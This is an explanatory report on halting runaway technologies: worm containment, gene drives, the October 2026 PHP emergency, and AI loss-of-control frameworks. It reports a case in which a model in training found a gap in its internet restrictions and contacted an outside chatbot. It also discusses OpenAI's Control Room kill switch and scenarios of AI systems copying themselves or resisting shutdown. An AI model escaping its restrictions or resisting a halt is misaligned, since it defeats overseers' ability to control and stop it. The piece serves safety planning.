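*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated how fast defenders would have to react to contain a computer worm. Its basic case resembled Code Red, with about 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected one trying ten random internet addresses a second. With roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses, an infected machine found a new machine to infect about every 20 minutes.

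The study compared two defences against the worm. The first blocks all traffic from a machine some time after it becomes infected. To keep the worm to less than 1% of vulnerable machines over 24 hours, this defence had to react within about 20 minutes. An infected machine takes about that long to infect one other, so, as in an epidemic, containment depends on keeping the average number of new infections per case below one. The second defence recognises the worm's code and blocks it wherever it appears. It could start as late as two hours into the outbreak, because it stops the worm spreading from newly infected machines as well as known ones.

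Those times assume that every network takes part. Filters at the largest internet providers worked better than filters at many smaller customer networks, because so much traffic passes through the large providers. But if filters cover only 90% of routes, each machine infected by a worm like Code Red can still infect another every 200 minutes. The number of infected machines then doubles about every two hours and 20 minutes, enough to grow more than a thousandfold in a day.

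Defenders would have had much less time against Slammer. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, so the worm needed about 80 seconds to spread from one machine to 1% of the 75,000 it eventually infected. Nobody can identify an unknown program, write a filter and persuade the world's internet providers to install it that quickly. Moore, Shannon and colleagues concluded that a defence would have to work automatically, within minutes and on nearly all routes. But an automatic filter that mistook ordinary traffic for a worm would block that traffic everywhere at once, so the filter would need staged testing too.

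A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring. With a perfect drive, a parent with one copy passes it to all of them. If p is the share of a population's genes that lack the drive, then under random mating and with no harm to carriers,

p in the next generation = p²

A gene drive that starts at a frequency of 1% passes 99% after nine generations, which for many insects is within a year or two. Stopping further releases by then would achieve almost nothing. Biologists have proposed releasing a second drive to overwrite the first, but the second would also spread by itself and would not restore the original population. Some drives are designed to lose their effect after a number of generations. A limit like this has to be built into a self-copying technology before release, because nobody can add it to copies already in the wild.

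### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Sometimes a repair has to reach the whole world at once. PHP runs about 70% of websites, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). In August 2026, two security companies, Calif and Wiz, independently found critical flaws in PHP with the help of AI models, as Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe* reports. An attacker could make PHP run out of memory at the wrong moment, so that it treated half-finished data as complete. In some cases, this let the attacker take control of the server.

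Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw is, because they can compare the old code with the new, so PHP's developers planned to keep the details secret and release the fix everywhere on one day. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* reconstructs how the plan failed. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online. PHP moved the release forward by a day, to 14:00 on 21 October. Half an hour after PHP announced the change, Calif accidentally published a video of a working attack. Another company released repaired software more than six hours early. By the official release, more than 100 internet addresses had already used tools named after the flaw. Somebody may have known about the flaw by 17 October, when Amazon recorded an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers, according to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days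 before fix* (2026).

Britain's cybersecurity agency advised organisations that couldn't install the fix to take their systems offline. London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia took systems offline as a precaution, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Australia's cybersecurity agency took down the website carrying its own advice on the emergency. Guidance on responding to a failure should therefore be available somewhere the failure can't affect.

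Webglobe, a company that hosts websites on 1,200 servers, updated the supported versions of PHP in about three hours. PHP's developers issued no fix for older versions, so Webglobe used an outside developer's fixes for most of them. So many others tried to download these fixes that they overloaded the download servers. Webglobe wrote its own fixes for the oldest versions, and installing them took all of the next day.

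The repair went much more slowly across the internet. Nearly a week after the release, 11.2 million PHP services displayed the version number of a repaired version and 32.5 million that of a vulnerable one, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Another 60 million displayed no version number. Updates peaked at about 4.3 million a day on 22 and 23 October and then fell sharply. Some of the 32.5 million were probably safe, because repairs to older versions often leave the version number unchanged. But 73% of installations had been running versions that PHP's developers no longer supported, so most owners couldn't get the official fix through a simple update.

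The damage was much smaller than many people had feared. About three weeks after the release, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. In the most serious known campaign, attackers took over 24 firewalls in four countries, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*. Undiscovered break-ins could still raise the total.

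Much of the servers' protection seems to have come from differences between them. All had the same flaw, but an attack that worked on one rarely worked on the next, because the layout of a server's memory depends on its exact version of PHP, its extensions and the website it runs. This protection may not last, because in Hacktron's tests the most advanced AI models adapted the attack to a new target within hours, though the open models it tested failed.

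The small number of break-ins doesn't show that taking sites offline was a mistake. On 21 October nobody knew how reliable the attacks would become, and a day without a website does most organisations much less harm than losing control of a server. A hospital that needs its system to treat patients would have had much less reason to disconnect it.

Even a successful repair left work to do, because one form of the attack could read passwords and security keys from a server's memory. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* points out that a stolen password can still work after the fix is installed. Changing the password may not log out an intruder who is already in, so an exposed organisation has to replace its passwords and keys and also end all open sessions. Some organisations will put this off because it can break other systems that depend on them.

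### What OpenAI can stop in 35 seconds

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can stop its use without waiting for millions of owners to act. On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for halting its research jobs. Every job needs an identification number, and each time a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). If a person or a monitoring program has revoked that permission, the job gets no more output. The cutoff can take up to 35 seconds because the computers store recent permissions to save time.

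The design doesn't depend on the research job's own code to carry out a stop, which matters because researchers change that code often and may introduce errors. If Control Room breaks down, all requests for output fail. That is a sensible default for research, where an unnecessary stop mostly wastes time, but a hospital that relied on a model might be safer if the model kept running.

OpenAI's Control Room can stop an experiment with its models within 35 seconds, but only once it receives the order. In September 2026, a model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff had expected the job to stop automatically, but it didn't, and they were unsure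 whether it should have. Someone stopped it manually two and a half hours later. A faster switch would have saved little of that time if people had still been unsure whether to use it. Control Room lets monitors trigger a stop directly, which could remove the delay, but false alarms will then end jobs too. OpenAI hasn't published how often that happens, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

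Control Room covers research, while OpenAI has separate tools for withdrawing the models that customers use. Control Room also can't undo what a model has already done. The job's code may keep running without the model, and Control Room can't reach programs the model has left on other companies' computers. The number of machines infected by a worm as fast as Slammer could grow 17-fold in 35 seconds.

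OpenAI therefore also tries to limit what it would have to shut down to halt a model. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out of the isolated systems. If the isolation holds, stopping the company's own computers is enough to halt the models being trained. Models that customers use often need internet access to be useful, so they can't be isolated in the same way.

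### When an AI system is out of control

If an AI system had copied itself onto computers around the world, shutting down the developer's own copy would not stop the others. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Two proposed frameworks describe how governments and companies could prepare.

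Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, rate 12 scenarios from earlier studies by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. They distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps at great cost. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

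Stix and colleagues' practical advice is mostly about what to do before an emergency. They say companies should ask whether an AI system needs to work in a critical setting at all, and give it only the tools and permissions its task requires. A scheduling assistant that can't send money or install programs leaves less to halt if it fails. But they expect competition to push companies to give AI systems broad access anyway. A single malfunction could then cause a loss of control, even in a system with the right goals, so they also recommend emergency plans that are easy to carry out. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate how likely any of the scenarios is.

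The halt itself is the main subject of Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. Accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, call for circuit-breakers. These are automatic stops that people can quickly reset, like the rules that suspend trading when share prices plunge. A system that actively resists control calls for escalation, in which officials approve stronger measures one at a time and keep each in place until they have confirmed that it is safe to lift it. The measures come in three classes:

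- Class 0 affects at most a single data centre.
- Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, for example by disconnecting networks or groups of data centres.
- Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure widely, including electricity.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an AI system from removing it. If a copy survives on a disconnected computer, reconnecting the network could restart the emergency. The network may therefore have to stay off until the search for copies is finished, and the shutdown does more damage the longer it lasts. The framework doesn't cover how to detect a loss of control or how to tell an accident from deliberate resistance. These are serious gaps, because officials need to know whether they face an accident or resistance before they can choose between a circuit-breaker and escalation.

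*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, examined three last resorts against an AI that had escaped human control. The first was to explode a nuclear weapon high above the Earth, creating an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics and power grids. The others were to shut down the global internet and to use specialised AI programs against the escaped AI. None was reliable, and all risked catastrophic damage to people. Shutting down the internet, for example, would require thousands of separate networks to disconnect, and hospitals, payments and food deliveries rely on them.

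Gruetzemacher and Vermeer both say that a drastic halt could itself be a disaster. Gruetzemacher estimates that a Class 2 shutdown would probably affect billions of people by interrupting medical care and food and water supplies.

### Does resilience make drastic halts usable?

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a drastic halt if society can survive it, so that stores of food and medicine, or backup power, indirectly reduce the danger from AI. To test this, the threshold for stopping needs a small change, since cutting off a country's electricity harms people even if the threat is real. If S is the damage the halt does, D the damage from the threat if nobody stops it, and f the chance that the halt works, the halt is worthwhile if the probability p that the threat is real satisfies

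p > S / (f · D)

Suppose a shutdown would kill 100,000 people, the threat, if real, would kill 10 million, and the shutdown has a 50% chance of working. Officials should act if the probability that the threat is real is above 2%. If better preparation reduces the deaths from the shutdown to 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.2%. But if the shutdown has only a 5% chance of working, the threshold is 20% without the preparation and 2% with it. Preparation reduces the deaths a shutdown causes, but it doesn't help the shutdown reach a system that has spread to millions of private computers.

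Small halts suggest that a technology is easier to stop when people have a substitute or can do without it for a while. American officials could easily pause Johnson & Johnson's vaccine because they had two others, while South Africa's health workers had none. In October 2026, organisations could take their websites offline if they could manage without them for a day. Nobody has comparable evidence for a national or worldwide shutdown of power or networks, where shortages of water, fuel and medicine would make one another worse.

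People may also delay a shutdown because they are uncertain, not only because it would be disruptive. In OpenAI's September incident, stopping one research job would have disrupted little, but staff were unsure what to do. Gruetzemacher wants extremely strong confirmation before a Class 2 shutdown, which extra food stores wouldn't provide, and acknowledges that it may not be available quickly.

A lower threshold also causes more false alarms, and a series of needless shutdowns could do more damage than most real emergencies. Even a well-prepared country still needs strong evidence that the threat is real.

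Gruetzemacher also expects preparation to be politically easier than slowing AI development. Food stores and backup power are less controversial, and they would also help in a war or a pandemic. But Gruetzemacher acknowledges that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a global catastrophe, so preparation may still be difficult. The best argument for resilience is probably that it saves lives whatever causes the shutdown, including an attack or an accident rather than a deliberate halt. It may also make leaders more willing to order a halt, but that is speculative.

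### How dependence makes stopping harder

Halting a technology usually becomes more disruptive over time, even if the number of users stays the same. Suppose a hospital pharmacy handles 100 prescriptions an hour with a new AI system. In the first year, staff who remember the old method can handle 80 an hour without it. Five years later, some of them have left, nobody has taught the other staff the old method, and the pharmacy can handle only 30. A one-hour halt now delays 70 prescriptions, up from 20 in the first year.

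Suppose stopping the system at the right moment would avoid harm equal to 1,000 delayed prescriptions. Under the simpler formula for false alarms, p > S/(H + S), the threshold for stopping rises from about 2% in the first year to 6.5% in the sixth. Evidence that would have justified stopping in the first year is no longer enough in the sixth, although the system is just as dangerous. Managers who keep it running may be making the right decision for that day's patients, but it was a mistake to let the alternative disappear.

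Gruetzemacher calls the extreme case "slow capture", which closely resembles the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Even if people still have the skills to run an older system, other obstacles can prevent a return to it. The old program may be unable to read files the new one created. Suppliers of the old equipment may have closed, and warehouses may hold only a few days' stock because the new system orders so precisely. Two systems can also depend on each other, as when a power company needs the telephone network to coordinate a restart and the telephone network needs electricity. Each may have a recovery plan that works only if the other is running.

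The damage from a halt depends more on who relies on the stopped copies than on how many stop. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed less than 1% of Windows devices, but airlines and hospitals relied on some of them.

### What to preserve before a launch

A planner can keep a halt affordable by protecting four things before the launch, while the old methods still work.

A previous version is a useful fallback only if it lacks the new fault, somebody still maintains it and it can read current data. In the PHP emergency, the faulty code dated back to at least 2012, so returning to the previous year's version would not have removed the flaw, and many of the oldest versions had nobody to repair them. If a product's harm may take time to appear, the maker has to keep the previous version for longer than that delay plus the time needed to respond, which could mean years. The surest way to test the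 previous version is to move some real users back to it for a day.

Staff can fall back on manual work only if they keep practising it. If a pharmacy works without its AI system one day in 30 and handles 60% of its normal volume that day, it loses about 1.3% of its monthly output. Managers learn how much work staff can do without the system and notice if that amount is falling. They can then set a minimum, such as enough capacity for all urgent prescriptions, and stop expanding the AI system if staff fall below it.

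**Independent emergency access.** The people who order and carry out a halt need logins, telephones and instructions that don't depend on the product. Cloudflare's engineers lacked some of these when their own security checks locked them out. For power stations, Gruetzemacher suggests a physical shutdown that no hacker can override, and a restart that requires two people. Emergency access is also a target, since anyone who steals it can cause an outage. Several people should therefore have this access, but using it should require at least two of them unless a delay of a few minutes would matter.

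**An unexposed reserve.** This can be a region without the product, a stock of the older one or a group of computers with different software. It has to be separate in the respect that matters. CrowdStrike's customers who stayed a version behind were not a reserve, because the faulty file reached them anyway, but their Mac and Linux computers were. If the reserve is a share r of what the world needs and grows by a factor g each year, replacing everything takes

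years = ln(1/r) / ln(g)

A reserve that doubles every year takes almost seven years to meet the full need if it starts at 1% of that need, and two years if it starts at 25%. Seed can multiply that fast, as it did after the corn blight, but a reserve of vaccine factories or trained doctors would usually grow more slowly, so it has to be larger from the start.

Those who hold the reserve give up some of the new technology's benefits to protect everyone else. A farmer with the older seed may harvest less in most years, and a hospital that trains its staff in two methods pays for both. Few will do this for long at their own expense, so the launch budget should include payments to them for as long as a hidden fault could still appear.
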